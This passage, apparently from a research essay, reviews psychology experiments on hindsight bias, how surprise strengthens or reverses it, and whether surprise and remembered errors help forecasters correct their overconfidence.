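If learning is valuable and the bias is small, the benefit may outweigh the harm of a distorted memory. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and described the overall effect as small, with a correlation of 0.17. That corresponds to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between equal-sized groups that do and don't know the outcome. They found less bias among people who were familiar with the task, as RAFT later predicted. The bias also differed between events that happened and events that did not. They took this as a sign that it comes mainly from how people think and not from a wish to look good.

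They also estimated how many people would decide differently because of the bias. The minimum was zero, and the maximum was between 7% and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. The share is limited because the bias changes a decision only if it moves a probability estimate across a threshold. Someone who buys insurance whenever a risk seems above 50% will change their decision if the bias moves their estimate from 45% to 55%, but not if it moves it from 10% to 20%.

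This is reassuring about most single decisions, though 27% of people is not a negligible share. It is less reassuring about a forecaster who revises the same view of the world after many outcomes, because small errors in the same direction can add up. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham discuss situations where such a small effect could matter. They also warn that almanac questions, which ask for facts such as a country's population, can produce an unusually large bias. Gross and colleagues used such questions, so the distortion they measured may be larger than the one that affects forecasts.

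### Better answers and unchanged confidence

In all these studies, people learned the answers. They found out about blood pressure, populations or sugar, and in the estimation experiments they applied this knowledge to new cases. None of the results measures calibration learning, which would require asking people how sure they were of their new answers. Hertwig and colleagues caution that RAFT does not cover judgments of confidence. Gross and colleagues use "recalibration" to mean a better sense of the scale of the numbers, not better-judged confidence.

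A person can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. Suppose someone's estimates of populations typically miss by 20 million, but the person claims to be within 10 million. After studying some true figures, the person typically misses by 12 million and claims to be within 6 million. An experiment that scored only accuracy would count this as a success, even though the typical miss is still twice what the person claims.

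People can also become better calibrated without remembering any errors. If someone is 80% sure of every answer and gets 64% right, learning enough to get 69% right will narrow the gap, provided the person doesn't also become surer. These experiments did not test whether people become surer as they learn.

Fischhoff's side can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that people may learn a fact while losing the evidence that they were wrong. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, the learning is real, but people don't notice how much they have learned. Peter may now be better at predicting elections, but he thinks he has predicted one more correctly than he has. If he uses that record to decide how much to bet next time, he will bet too much.

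The sugar experiment contains both the learning and the loss. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues report that people who went on to see the true figures had missed the sugar content of drinks by about 20.3 grams on average. Their recalled estimates were about 5.1 grams closer to the truth, so memory had hidden a quarter of the error. For oils and fats, where the original errors were much smaller, memory hid about 27%. (The overall loss was smaller, since these figures exclude the estimates that people recalled exactly.)

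But on new drinks, the same people missed by about 10.8 grams on average, about 9.5 grams less than in their original estimates. They had learned so much about sugar that their real errors shrank more than their remembered ones. Someone who judged their own reliability from remembered errors would expect to miss by about 15.2 grams on the next drink, and so would be too cautious rather than too confident.

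This suggests that a false memory of past errors is more likely to cause overconfidence when the outcome of one case teaches little about the next. Someone who sees the true sugar content of 32 foods learns a lot that applies to the next food, but someone who watches one government fall may learn little that applies to the next, so their real errors stay large while the errors they remember shrink. Most political and technological forecasters are closer to the second situation. This is an inference from the size of the two effects, and it assumes that people use remembered errors to decide how sure to be.

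A more philosophical defense holds that people who have forgotten a forecast ought to shift their guess about it toward the outcome. The essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* argues that anyone who trusts their own judgment should expect their past probabilities to be correlated with the truth. Suppose someone can't remember whether they gave an event a 30% or a 70% chance, and thinks each equally likely. Their best guess at the old forecast is 50%. Then the event happens. If their forecasts are well calibrated, 70% is now the more likely answer, and the best guess becomes

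(0.7 × 70%) + (0.3 × 30%) = 58%

A commenter on the essay objected that this cannot excuse someone who reports their current estimate as their old one, and the arithmetic supports the objection. The person now knows that the event happened, but should still put their old forecast at 58%, not 100%.

The calculation also assumes that the forecasts were good. If events that this person put at 30% and at 70% both happened half the time, knowing the outcome would not help identify which number they had given, and the best guess should stay at 50%. So a forecaster who fills in forgotten forecasts this way cannot use them to check whether the original forecasts were good.

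## The argument that large surprises survive hindsight

People who have forgotten a forecast may still remember how they felt when they heard the result. If it astonished them, they can infer that they had given it a low probability. Some psychologists think that strong surprise therefore shrinks hindsight bias or even reverses it. If they are right, Fischhoff's argument applies mainly to milder surprises, and people still have evidence of their worst forecasting errors.

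Mazursky and Ofir (1990) reported in *I could never have expected it to happen* that people who met unexpected events sometimes said they had not expected them, and recalled predictions opposite to their later judgments. In *we don't expect it happened*, Mark and Mellor (1994) doubted that this was reversed hindsight bias. They objected that the participants had rated the quality of products, not the likelihood of events. They also suggested that the surprising product may have changed the other ratings by contrast, as a decent meal can seem poor straight after an excellent one, or that people may have marked similar products down to make one look superior. Mazursky and Ofir rejected all three objections in *"I knew it all along" under all conditions?* (1996), but agreed that hindsight bias in general is robust.

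*Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?* (Ofir and Mazursky, 1997) reported three more experiments. People showed the usual bias when their surprise was low or moderate, and reversed bias when it was high. Ofir and Mazursky argued that a very surprising outcome makes people notice how far it is from what they knew, so they look for an explanation. Fischhoff had supposed that people absorb an outcome without effort.

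By contrast, the earlier paper *Expectation-outcome consistency and hindsight bias* (Schkade and Kilbourne, 1991) found more hindsight bias when an outcome contradicted expectations than when it confirmed them. In two experiments, 308 people evaluated employees' decisions by estimating how likely a good outcome had been. Some outcomes fitted what the employee's record or current action suggested, and others contradicted it. In some cases, the bias disappeared when the outcome confirmed expectations. It was largest when people had high expectations and the outcome was bad, as when a manager sees a reliable employee's project fail and decides that failure was always likely.

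### Two stages of surprise

Such a failure is unexpected, but the manager can probably think of a reason for it. Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, Defense, or Making Sense*, used this difference to reconcile the conflicting results. He distinguished initial surprise, which people feel when an outcome violates their expectations, from "resultant" surprise, which remains after they have tried to explain the outcome.

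People make little effort to explain an outcome they expected, so they show little hindsight bias. When an outcome surprises them, they look for reasons. If they find some, the outcome comes to seem likely and the bias is strong. If they find none, they stay surprised, and the bias shrinks or reverses.

| Outcome | If people use surprise as a clue to their forecast | If the bias comes from explaining the outcome |
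|---|---|---|
| Expected | Usual bias | Little or no bias |
| Unexpected but explained | Reduced or reversed bias, if they still feel surprised | Strong bias |
| Unexpected and unexplained | Reduced or reversed bias | Reduced or reversed bias |

Both accounts predict a reversal after a baffling event, so finding one does not help distinguish them. Expected outcomes and explained surprises are better tests.

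Pezzo found support for his model in four experiments. But Foster and Keane (2015), in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, point out that he did not directly measure whether people tried to explain the outcome or succeeded. Some indirect evidence suggests that explaining takes effort. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Nestler, Blank and von Collani in which people who had to keep a two-digit number in mind showed hindsight bias, but those given an eight-digit number did not, perhaps because they had too little attention left to work out why the outcome had happened. However, people kept the number in mind both when they learned the outcome and when they tried to recall their answers, so it could have interfered with either.

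### How surprise changes a remembered forecast

In *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias* (2007), Müller and Stahlberg proposed that surprise affects a reconstructed forecast in three ways. People may use the feeling as a clue to how wrong they were, so that an expert who was stunned by the Soviet collapse concludes they must have given it a low probability. Surprise may also make the expert look for reasons why the Communist Party fell, which can make its fall look likely and raise the probability they remember giving it. Finally, surprise may bias that search, so that the expert more easily remembers things that fit the surprise, such as signs that the party was secure, and tests possible explanations against the old expectation that it would survive.

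A successful explanation therefore increases hindsight bias, while the direct clue and the biased search reduce it. Blank, Musch and Pohl report that Müller and Stahlberg successfully tested the model in three experiments, using a new method to separate these effects. The model can explain why studies find opposite results, but a researcher would need to know how strong each effect will be to predict the result of a new study.

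An experiment by Schwarz and Stahlberg, which Bernstein and colleagues also describe, supports the idea that people infer an old answer from their sense of how wrong it was. The researchers told some participants that their original answers had been close to the truth, and others that theirs had been too high or too low. The participants who believed they had been close showed more hindsight bias. In this experiment the researchers supplied the clue about how wrong the answers were, but people could plausibly also get one from how surprised they feel.

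People may also judge how likely an outcome was by how hard it is to imagine a different one. Ash (2006), in *Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?*, describes a study by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker in which some people listed two reasons why things could have turned out differently, and others tried to list ten. Listing two had no significant effect on hindsight bias, but trying to list ten increased it. Presumably people struggled to reach ten and took this as a sign that the actual outcome had been likely. Ash objects that a theory that appeals to both the reasons people find and how easily they find them can explain any result of such a study.

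### Surprises that increase the bias

Several experiments have found more bias after surprising outcomes. *The Effects Of Hindsight Bias On Auditors' Confidence In Going-Concern Judgments* (Anderson, 2011) cites a 1992 study by Reimers and Butler in which auditors evaluated companies' internal controls and chose audit opinions. The auditors showed significant hindsight bias after learning of a surprising outcome, but not after an unsurprising one. This fits Pezzo's model better than the idea that surprise protects people from the bias, and it comes from professionals doing familiar work. But a significant result in one condition and a nonsignificant result in the other do not by themselves establish that the amount of bias differed.

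Ash and Comer (2007), in *The Role of Expectation and Memory in the Hindsight Bias Effect*, tested expectations more directly. They gave 135 undergraduates a description of an upcoming tennis match, with 21 pieces of information favoring one player and 13 favoring the other. The students rated each player's chances, read who had won, and rated how surprised they were. A week later they tried to remember their original ratings. Students who had read that the underdog won showed the usual hindsight bias, but those who had read that the favorite won showed none. Ash and Comer concluded that only Pezzo's kind of model fitted their results.

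The upset was surprising but easy to explain, because the students had already read 13 points in the underdog's favor. So the experiment shows what happens after a surprise that people can explain, but provides little evidence about baffling ones.

Ordinary forgetting could also produce this pattern. People who only half remember a forecast may guess nearer the middle of the scale. Suppose everyone's memory drifts 5 points toward 50%, and knowing the outcome moves it another 5 points toward what happened. Someone who gave the favorite a 65% chance and saw it win will remember 65%, because the two shifts cancel. Someone who gave the underdog 35% and saw it win will remember 45%. Researchers would find no bias after the expected result and a 10-point bias after the upset, even though knowing the outcome had the same effect on both people. To rule this out, Ash and Comer would have needed a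 group that recalled its ratings without learning who won.

Ash's own experiment from the year before largely avoids this problem, because its stories gave equal support to both sides and the average forecast was near the middle of the scale. The 133 students read about either a tennis match or an ancient battle, marked how likely each side was to win, and then learned the outcome. One group read nothing more, a second read an argument by fans or historians that repeated the facts in the winner's favor, and a third read one that repeated the facts in the loser's favor. A week later, all the students tried to recall their original marks.

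The students reminded of the loser's strengths reported the most surprise and also showed the most hindsight bias. Their marks shifted by 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 in each of the other groups. The reminders should have reduced the bias if people absorb outcomes automatically, as Fischhoff thought, or if they use surprise as a clue. Pezzo's model predicts this larger shift, since a more surprising outcome gives people more to explain. But it also predicts that reminders of the winner's strengths should reduce the bias, and they did not.

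This is weak evidence for any theory, because Ash found no statistically reliable difference between the groups. He calculated that his experiment had only a 17% chance of detecting one, and that a good test would need about four times as many students. The safest conclusion is that he found no sign that contradictory information reduces the bias.

Yopchick and Kim found reversed bias when the better-disciplined army lost, but their participants judged what an uninformed reader would have expected, whereas Ash's students recalled their own opinions. Ash's students also had a week to get used to the result. If explaining a surprise takes time, the delay could account for some of the difference, but neither experiment varied it.

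### Explaining a surprise away

Pezzo's model requires that explanations reduce surprise. *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do* (Foster and Keane, 2013) tested this with nine short stories about everyday life. In one, Rebecca swims at the beach and, after drying herself, notices that her skin has turned red or, in another version, turquoise. Sunburn is a familiar explanation for red skin, but few people have a ready explanation for turquoise skin. Half of the 40 students wrote down the first explanation they could think of for each ending, while the others answered two simple questions about the story. All of them then rated the ending from 1 (not surprised) to 7 (very surprised).

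Students who explained the endings rated their surprise at 4.40 on average, compared with 5.27 for those who answered questions. The kind of ending made a bigger difference. Endings with familiar explanations averaged 3.92, and stranger ones averaged 5.73. Writing an explanation reduced surprise by about the same amount for both kinds.

Foster and Keane found both effects again with 60 more students, who this time imagined themselves as the character in the story. In one story, a diner asks for a knife and either learns that the restaurant has none or is brought a banana. In the eight experiments they reported in 2015, the best predictor of how surprising people found an outcome was how hard it was to explain. People found outcomes more surprising when asked for several explanations instead of one, presumably because coming up with several was harder.

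On their account, surprise is a sense of how much mental work an explanation takes. They compare the deaths of Margaret Thatcher, who was old and in declining health, and Michael Jackson, who was younger and seemed fit from dancing. If people had known about Jackson's injuries and self-medication, his death would have been easier to forecast and less surprising. Learning these facts only afterwards can also make his death less surprising, even though people had no better reason to expect it beforehand.

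The stories were invented, and nobody had made a forecast before reading the ending. The experiments therefore show that explanations reduce the feeling of surprise, but not that they change what people remember predicting. *The Role of Surprise in Learning* (2018) has the same limitation. It reports that people recalled surprising outcomes more accurately when the outcomes were hard to explain, but a forecaster could remember an outcome accurately and still misremember the probability they had given it.

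### Feeling surprised but misremembering the forecast

That combination occurs, at least with invented events. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, Groß and Bayen (2021) played recordings of 16 everyday situations to 46 younger and 45 older adults, who imagined themselves in each. Before hearing the ending, participants rated on 100-point scales how well they expected the situation to turn out, whether they knew how it would end, and whether the ending was already determined. They then heard each story again with a good or bad ending, recalled their expectation, and rated how foreseeable and inevitable the ending had been.

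On average, people remembered their expectations as 7.2 points closer to the ending than they had been. But they rated the ending as 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than they had before. So the same people showed ordinary hindsight bias in memory and reversed bias in their other judgments. The older adults misremembered their expectations more than the younger ones did, but the two groups did not differ in how their other judgments changed.

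Groß and Bayen did not ask participants how surprised they were. They suggest that people found the endings hard to explain because the stories gave no reasons for them, which would fit Pezzo's model. But some of the fall in foreseeability ratings may not have been bias. Participants mostly expected good endings, and half of the stories ended badly. Someone who felt sure that a story would end well is right to say, after hearing that it didn't, that they had not known how it would turn out. The ratings did fall more after bad endings, and Groß and Bayen acknowledge that optimistic expectations could explain this.

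The result matters for learning calibration, which depends on remembering the probability given as well as the feeling of surprise. A forecaster may sincerely say "I never saw it coming" and still remember giving the event a 30% chance when they actually gave it 20%. They would know they had been wrong but would underestimate the size of their error.

People may also have a motive for calling an event unforeseeable. Bernstein and colleagues describe a 1991 study in which Mark and Mellor asked people about layoffs. Workers who had lost their jobs thought the layoffs had been less foreseeable than workers who had kept theirs and other members of the community did. If nobody could have seen the layoffs coming, the workers who lost their jobs need not blame themselves for being unprepared. Pezzo's results suggest that people may call an event unforeseeable for this reason only when they feel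 responsible for what happened.

Disappointment can also increase hindsight bias. After the 1999 election for prime minister of Israel, the losing candidate's supporters overestimated how likely the winner's victory had been, and showed more hindsight bias than the winner's supporters. They may have found it comforting to think that their candidate never had a chance. In *Controllability and hindsight components*, Blank and Peters tested two explanations for such conflicting results in an experiment with 210 people. They found strong support for the idea that people judge an event as less foreseeable but more inevitable, and some evidence that it also matters whether people could have controlled the event. The same person could therefore think that a defeat was bound to happen and that nobody could have predicted it.

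Reversed hindsight bias thus distorts memory too. A forecaster who gave an event 40% but remembers giving it 20% will think their forecast was worse than it was and may overcorrect. A forecaster who decides that the event was unforeseeable may not correct anything, because they see no better forecast to aim for.

### Which surprises people are most likely to lose

If explanations remove surprise, and any surprise that remains protects people from hindsight bias, then the surprises that fade should mostly be moderate ones and those that are quickly explained. Surprisal alone would not determine which surprises last, because even an event that a forecaster put at 1% may stop feeling surprising if newspapers report a convincing cause the next morning.

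In a 2011 experiment that Bernstein and colleagues describe, Calvillo and Gomes tested the part of this prediction about the size of a surprise. Participants watched animations of traffic, some of which ended in a crash, and stopped them when they were certain a crash was coming. In the hindsight condition, they first saw how the animation ended, then watched it again and judged when someone who hadn't seen it would stop it. A separate group had rated how surprising the crashes were. Participants showed no hindsight bias for unsurprising crashes. For moderately surprising ones, they thought other people would see the crash coming sooner than they had themselves. For the most surprising crashes, they thought other people would see it later.

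Pezzo's model predicts this pattern, and hindsight bias could not have distorted the surprise ratings because different people made them. The result also agrees with Ofir and Mazursky's finding that high surprise reverses the bias, though they found the usual bias when surprise was low. But judging when someone will notice a crash is very different from remembering a probability. The most surprising crashes may also have come with the least warning, in which case participants had good reason to expect others to notice them late.

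There is less direct evidence about the role of explanations. Foster and Keane cite a 2009 study by Nestler and Egloff in which people judged highly surprising outcomes to be more inevitable when they could explain them. This suggests that even a large surprise can disappear in hindsight. Foster and Keane see an emerging consensus that surprise can reduce hindsight bias in specific circumstances. They report that Roese and Vohs similarly concluded that surprising outcomes increase the bias only when people find a coherent explanation.

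This conclusion fits most of the conflicting results, but partly because researchers can apply it after the fact. They can say that people explained the surprising outcome when the bias increases, and that they failed to explain it when the bias decreases. Ash similarly argued that Pezzo's model could not make clear predictions without a theory of what makes something surprising. A stronger test would have one group rate how easy each outcome is to explain, and then measure how accurately other people remember their forecasts of it.

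There is reasonable evidence so far that hindsight bias is weaker or reversed after very surprising outcomes, but it comes mainly from judgments of foreseeability and of what other people would have thought. There is much less evidence that strong surprise preserves people's accurate memory of their own forecasts. Ash's students recalled their forecasts after a week, and Groß and Bayen's participants after 10 to 15 minutes. Political forecasters may look back after several years, by which time historians and journalists have offered explanations for events that were baffling at the time. Even if the forecasters still find the outcome surprising, it might not change their next forecasts.

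## Experiments on whether surprise corrects later confidence

Fischhoff's argument works only if hindsight bias makes people less surprised by events, and if people who are less surprised do less to correct their confidence. The evidence that hindsight bias reduces surprise is mixed. There is even less evidence that surprise corrects confidence, and the two most direct tests, both in the same paper, had opposite results.

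### Surprise and the next guess

Many people remain overconfident even though they are often wrong. Moore and Schatz wondered whether this was because being wrong doesn't surprise them. In their Study 1, 446 online workers each guessed the weights of five strangers from photographs and estimated the chance that each guess was within ten pounds. Their average estimate was 66%, but they were right only 36% of the time. They were about as confident when they were wrong (65.7% on average) as when they were right (66.3%).

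Participants rated their surprise at 60.6 out of 100 on average after a wrong guess, compared with 28.6 after a right one. After wrong guesses, each extra point of confidence went with about 0.6 points more surprise. So overconfident people do notice their confident errors, at least when they see the answer right after guessing.

In Study 2, Moore and Schatz looked at what people did next. They asked 115 people for twenty estimates each, ten of weights and ten of the numbers on balls about to come out of a bingo cage. For each estimate, people gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. An answer outside the range counted as an error.

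People were less confident in the round after an error. But when Moore and Schatz added surprise to the analysis, it had no effect of its own (B = 0.002, p = 0.89). Among people who had just been wrong, those who were more surprised were no less confident in the next round. Moore and Schatz called this "a profound failure" of surprise to correct later confidence.

If that is right, hindsight bias cannot harm calibration by dulling surprise, because the surprise wasn't correcting anything. It could still harm calibration by hiding people's errors, since people did respond to those. Study 2 could not test this, because participants learned whether they were right immediately after each guess and didn't need to remember anything. The Soviet expert who remembered a 20% forecast as 70% did not get such immediate feedback and had to rely on memory.

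Study 2 was also poorly suited to detecting a correction, because the participants' ranges were not overconfident. Their 50% ranges contained the answer about 66% of the time for bingo balls and 69% for weights, so better calibration required narrower ranges. Participants also could not learn anything about the next bingo draw from earlier rounds, because a range that covers half the numbers has a 50% chance of containing the ball regardless of previous draws.

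Moore and Schatz came to distrust the ranges as a measure of confidence because people who gave wider ranges tended to say they were more confident. They found this contradictory, since a wide range implies uncertainty. But the answers may be consistent, because at least for the bingo balls, Moore and Schatz had asked how confident people were that the number would fall within their range, and a wider range is more likely to contain it.

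The width of the range also did not predict how surprised people were by an error. Moore and Schatz suggested that two effects might have canceled out: confident people were surprised to be wrong, and people who gave wide ranges were surprised that even a wide range had missed. They also cited earlier research in which people made their 50% ranges about as wide as their 98% ranges.

They therefore dropped the ranges in Study 3. In ten rounds, 151 people guessed a weight, and in ten others they guessed the number of heads in ten coin flips. They rated from 1 to 100 how confident they were of being within ten pounds or one head. Surprise now seemed to correct later confidence. The more surprised people were in one round, the less confident they were in the next (B = −0.10, p < 0.001), and once the analysis included surprise, whether they had been right no longer predicted their confidence.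 Average confidence fell from 60% in the first round to 53% in the last, closer to the 50% of guesses that were right overall.

The coin-flip results make it doubtful that this is calibration learning. Someone who always guesses five heads will be within one head about 66% of the time, so a bad round is no reason to be less confident in the next. Participants were right in 61% of the coin rounds and only 40% of the weight rounds, yet Moore and Schatz found no reliable difference in confidence between the two. Better-calibrated people would have been much more confident about the coins. A general loss of confidence improves calibration on the weights but worsens it on the coins.

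The link between surprise and later confidence could also arise without any learning. Someone who lacks confidence will be surprised to be right, and will probably lack confidence in the next round too. Ruling this out would require controlling for confidence in the earlier round, but the analysis that Moore and Schatz describe included only surprise and whether the guess was right. Surprise may also have stood in for the size of the error. Misses of 11 and 60 pounds both count as wrong, but the larger miss is more surprising and is a better reason to be less confident.

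The effect was small. A surprise one standard deviation above average went with a drop of two or three points on the 100-point confidence scale if the coefficient is standardized, or a fraction of a point if it is in the original units.

Study 3 could have provided a better test. Before each round, a randomly chosen half of the participants predicted how surprised they would be if they were right and if they were wrong. They later reported more surprise than the others, averaging 4.04 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.39. If surprise corrects confidence, they should also have lost more of their overconfidence over the twenty rounds. Moore and Schatz did not report that comparison.

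The researchers concluded that either surprise doesn't always reduce confidence or the effect is hard to measure consistently. They also thought higher stakes might change the result in either direction. Someone who bites into an unexpectedly hot pepper may be wary of the next one, but religious believers don't always become less certain when a prophecy fails.

A strong surprise might not lead to a correction if people dismiss it. Munnich and Ranney point out that people sometimes treat surprising information as an isolated case, or reject it because they can't make sense of it. Sometimes they are right to, as when the information is false. A forecaster who gave an event a 1% chance and saw it happen may decide it was a fluke. That can be reasonable, because even if the forecaster is well calibrated, about one in a hundred such events should happen.

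### Auditors and a troubled company

Anderson tested a more direct claim, that hindsight bias makes people overconfident. She noted that earlier researchers had assumed this without testing it, and that some had suggested changing auditors' training to reduce the bias. The claim might not hold for auditors, because other research had found that people who know more about a subject tend to be less overconfident.

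She gave 114 auditors from international accounting firms a file on a real chemical manufacturer under a false name. The file contained equal numbers of encouraging and worrying facts. The auditors then opened a sealed envelope. A third of them learned that the company had filed for bankruptcy the following year, a third learned that it had survived, and the rest received no news. All of them estimated the company's chance of surviving that year, ignoring anything they had learned about the outcome, and rated their confidence in the estimate from 0 to 6.

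| News in the envelope | Average estimated chance of survival | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 3.4 |
| Bankruptcy | 54.4% | 3.3 |
| Survival | 67.0% | 3.9 |

The auditors showed hindsight bias in both directions, but the differences in confidence were not statistically reliable (p = 0.12). The news of bankruptcy had no effect on the audit opinions that partners and managers chose. Of the 19 who had read it, nine would have issued a clean opinion, nine would have added a warning about the company's survival, and one would have declined to give an opinion. The 19 who had no news split identically.

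This is evidence against the idea that hindsight bias automatically makes people feel surer of whatever they have just judged. But Anderson acknowledges that the sample was small. With 38 auditors in each group, she was likely to detect a difference between two groups only if it was at least about three-quarters of a point. The bankruptcy news also pulled estimates toward 50%, where people feel least sure, so hindsight bias might have lowered confidence in that group.

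The experiment provides little evidence about calibration learning because it used only one company, which could only survive or fail. That single outcome can't show whether an auditor who gave the company a 67% chance was well calibrated. Adding more auditors would not help, because they would all be judging the same company.

The auditors also didn't make a forecast before opening the envelope, so they had no error of their own to learn from. Fischhoff worried that an auditor who thinks a bankruptcy was obvious will be too sure about the next company. To test that, Anderson would have had to give the auditors more companies to judge and compare their confidence with how often they were right.

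### Surprise and remembering the answer

The evidence that surprise helps people learn the correct answer is much stronger. *Predicting as a learning strategy* (Brod, 2021) describes an experiment by Butterfield and Metcalfe in which students answered trivia questions, rated their confidence and saw the correct answers. When retested five minutes later, the students were more likely to have corrected the errors they had been most confident about. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect.

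Butterfield and Metcalfe suggested that people pay more attention to corrections of confident errors because those errors are more surprising. Later experiments supported this. Fazio and Marsh found that after a confident error, people better remembered both the right answer and irrelevant details such as the color of the text. Butterfield and Mangels recorded electrical signs of surprise in the brain when people saw the correct answers, and these signs correlated with remembering the answers later.

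Surprise may not be the whole explanation. Bernstein and colleagues describe a study by Metcalfe and Finn in which people who had made an error got a second guess. They were more likely to guess correctly if they had been confident in their first answer. People tend to be confident about subjects they know something about, so they may have half known the right answer, which would make it easier to learn. If so, they are partly right when they say they "knew it all along".

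People can correct a confident error without becoming more cautious about other questions. Suppose someone answers ten questions with 90% confidence in each and gets seven right. They learn the three answers they missed, then retake the test and get all ten right, again with 90% confidence. They now seem slightly underconfident. But if they answer ten new questions with 90% confidence and get seven right, they are as overconfident as before. If an experiment retested only the old questions, learning the answers would look like better calibration.

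The study of 95 eighth-grade students has the same limitation. In it, Munnich, Ranney and Song (2007), in *Surprise, Surprise*, compared how wrong each student's first estimate was with how wrong the number they later recalled was. They measured each error as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller, so an estimate of twice the true figure and an estimate of half of it were equally wrong. They then calculated

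improvement = error in first estimate / error in recalled figure

A score above 1 meant the student had moved closer to the truth. Students improved more on the figures that had surprised them more (p = 0.02). The most surprising figure was the rate of legal immigration to the United States, about 3 people a year for every 1,000 residents, and the average improvement on this question was nearly nineteenfold. The result held when the researchers left that question out. For ten of the sixteen questions, though, the average score was below 1. The researchers thought many students had forgotten the less surprising figures and were guessing again with less effort.

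Guessing again could also produce part of the result. A student who first estimates 300 immigrants per 1,000 residents is wrong by a factor of 100 and will probably be very surprised by the true figure. If the student has forgotten that figure eight days later and guesses 60, the error falls to a factor of 20, a fivefold improvement. Students with the worst first estimates are both the most surprised and the most likely to improve by chance. Ruling this out would require comparing students whose first estimates were equally wrong but who were surprised to different degrees.

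Accounts of how long the benefit lasted also conflict. Munnich and Ranney wrote in their later review that surprise predicted recall only at the eight-day delay. In the original paper, Munnich and colleagues reported that the effect held at both eight days and twelve weeks. They based this on finding no reliable difference between the two delays, which is weaker evidence of a lasting benefit than finding the effect in the twelve-week results alone. The students also recalled different questions at each delay, which makes the delays hard to compare.

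In a smaller experiment in the same paper, 14 high school students said how high or low each figure would have to be to surprise them, and how confident they were that the truth lay between those limits. When the truth fell outside the limits, the students who had been most confident generally reported the most surprise. This agrees with Moore and Schatz's Study 1 and suggests that surprise ratings partly reflect how wrong people thought they were.

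Bernstein and colleagues found no correlation between hindsight bias and learning the correct answers when they used questions with numerical answers, such as how many keys a piano has. When they used multiple-choice questions, people with more hindsight bias learned more. Neither result is what we would expect if surprise helps people learn answers and hindsight bias reduces surprise, because people with more hindsight bias should then learn fewer answers.

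### Decisions with money at stake

In most of these experiments, people had little to lose by being overconfident. In *Never underestimate your opponent* (Danz, 2020), overconfidence could cost them money. Participants chose between entering a tournament, in which their pay depended on beating others, and taking a fixed rate for each piece of work. Before choosing, they saw how some of their competitors had performed on earlier tasks. Danz randomly varied whether they also had information about those tasks that the competitors had lacked.

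People with this hindsight information valued a place in the tournament 19% more highly. The extra entrants were mostly poor performers who would have done better to stay out. Danz argues that people who know the solution to a problem overestimate how much others knew when they faced it. A competitor who struggled with a hard problem therefore looks weak to them, and they become too confident of winning.

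This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than Biais and Weber's correlation between bankers' bias and their performance, because Danz randomly assigned who had hindsight. It shows that hindsight can lead people to make bad decisions about the future. But the process differs from the one Fischhoff described, in which people forget how wrong they were. Danz's participants misjudged how good their competitors were.

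Both mistakes could affect a forecaster. Someone who reads other people's failed forecasts while knowing what happened may conclude that those forecasters were fools and that doing better would be easy. The Navy made a similar mistake about Admiral Kimmel if it assumed that another admiral would have seen the attack coming.

In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied whether regular feedback on their own performance eventually corrects overconfidence among managers at a chain of food and beverage stores. Every quarter, the company ranked all its managers and paid them bonuses based on rank. The median bonus was about 22% of base salary for the quarter. Each manager received the full table of rankings and discussed it with a senior manager.

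In late 2015, 239 managers took part in the study. The researchers offered them about $22 for correctly predicting which fifth of that quarter's rankings they would finish in. They also offered a small payment to managers who recalled, to within ten places, the rank they had learned roughly two months earlier.

Of the managers whose results the researchers could compare with their predictions, 47% had predicted that they would finish in a better fifth than they did, and only 17% in a worse one. Some of these errors could have been bad luck, so the researchers also compared the managers' predictions with those of a statistical model based on each manager's past results. Among the 77 managers with long enough records, 48% had predicted better results than the model did, and 21% had predicted worse.

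Experience did not seem to help. Managers with at least two years in the job, who had seen at least eight quarterly rankings, predicted the right fifth 35% of the time, compared with 36% for newer managers. The more experienced managers were also just as overconfident.

The best-performing managers recalled their ranks quite accurately, but when the others misremembered, they usually recalled a better rank than they had achieved. The managers with the most flattering memories were especially likely to be overconfident about the coming quarter. When Huffman and colleagues added biased memory to a model of how managers should learn from their results, the model's predictions came closer to the managers' own.

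The managers misremembered what had happened, not what they had predicted, so this is not hindsight bias in the strict sense. But either kind of false memory can hide a forecasting error. Suppose a manager predicts finishing in the top quintile and finishes in the middle one, an error of two quintiles. The remembered error is only one quintile if the manager later recalls predicting the second-best quintile, or recalls the prediction correctly but remembers finishing in the second-best quintile.

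Some entrepreneurs make the first of these mistakes. PsyBlog's *Hindsight Bias: What It Is And How To Avoid It* describes a study by Cassar and Craig of 705 people who were about to start a business. About 40% later gave up. Before starting, this group had put their chance of success at 77.3% on average, but afterwards they remembered it as 58.8%. A founder who remembers 58.8% may think the venture was a reasonable gamble that failed, and see no reason to distrust their optimism about the next one.

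The study of managers cannot show that flattering memories caused their overconfidence. Huffman and colleagues think the managers may have had a motive for both, such as a wish to think well of themselves or stay motivated. If so, correcting a manager's memory of one bad quarter might not make the next prediction more realistic. The overconfident managers also performed no worse than the rest, so they may have had little reason to change. The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky* describes a similar pattern in three studies of about 900 stock investors, who remembered their past investments as doing better than they had and were overconfident about future ones.

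### Whether overconfidence causes hindsight bias

Overconfidence could also cause hindsight bias. People who have forgotten a forecast have to guess what it was, and those who think they forecast well will guess that it was close to what happened. Bernstein and colleagues describe a similar model by Winman, Juslin and Björkman, which predicts that people who were initially well calibrated will show less hindsight bias and overconfident people will show more.

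There is some evidence that people's beliefs about their own accuracy affect hindsight bias. Hoch and Loewenstein found the bias on questions of medium and high difficulty but not on easy ones. They thought that people who have seen the answer to a hard question recognize that it was hard, but don't realize how overconfident they would have been without the answer. Schwarz and Stahlberg's experiment is better evidence, because they changed people's beliefs about their accuracy and the bias changed too.

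There is experimental evidence that overconfidence increases hindsight bias and that hindsight increases overconfidence, although the two findings concern different kinds of overconfidence. Schwarz and Stahlberg increased hindsight bias by making people think their answers had been accurate. Danz made people overconfident about beating others by giving them the benefit of hindsight. If both effects occur in the same person, they could reinforce each other. A confident forecaster who had forgotten their forecasts would recall them as better than they were, and this seemingly good record would make them more confident.

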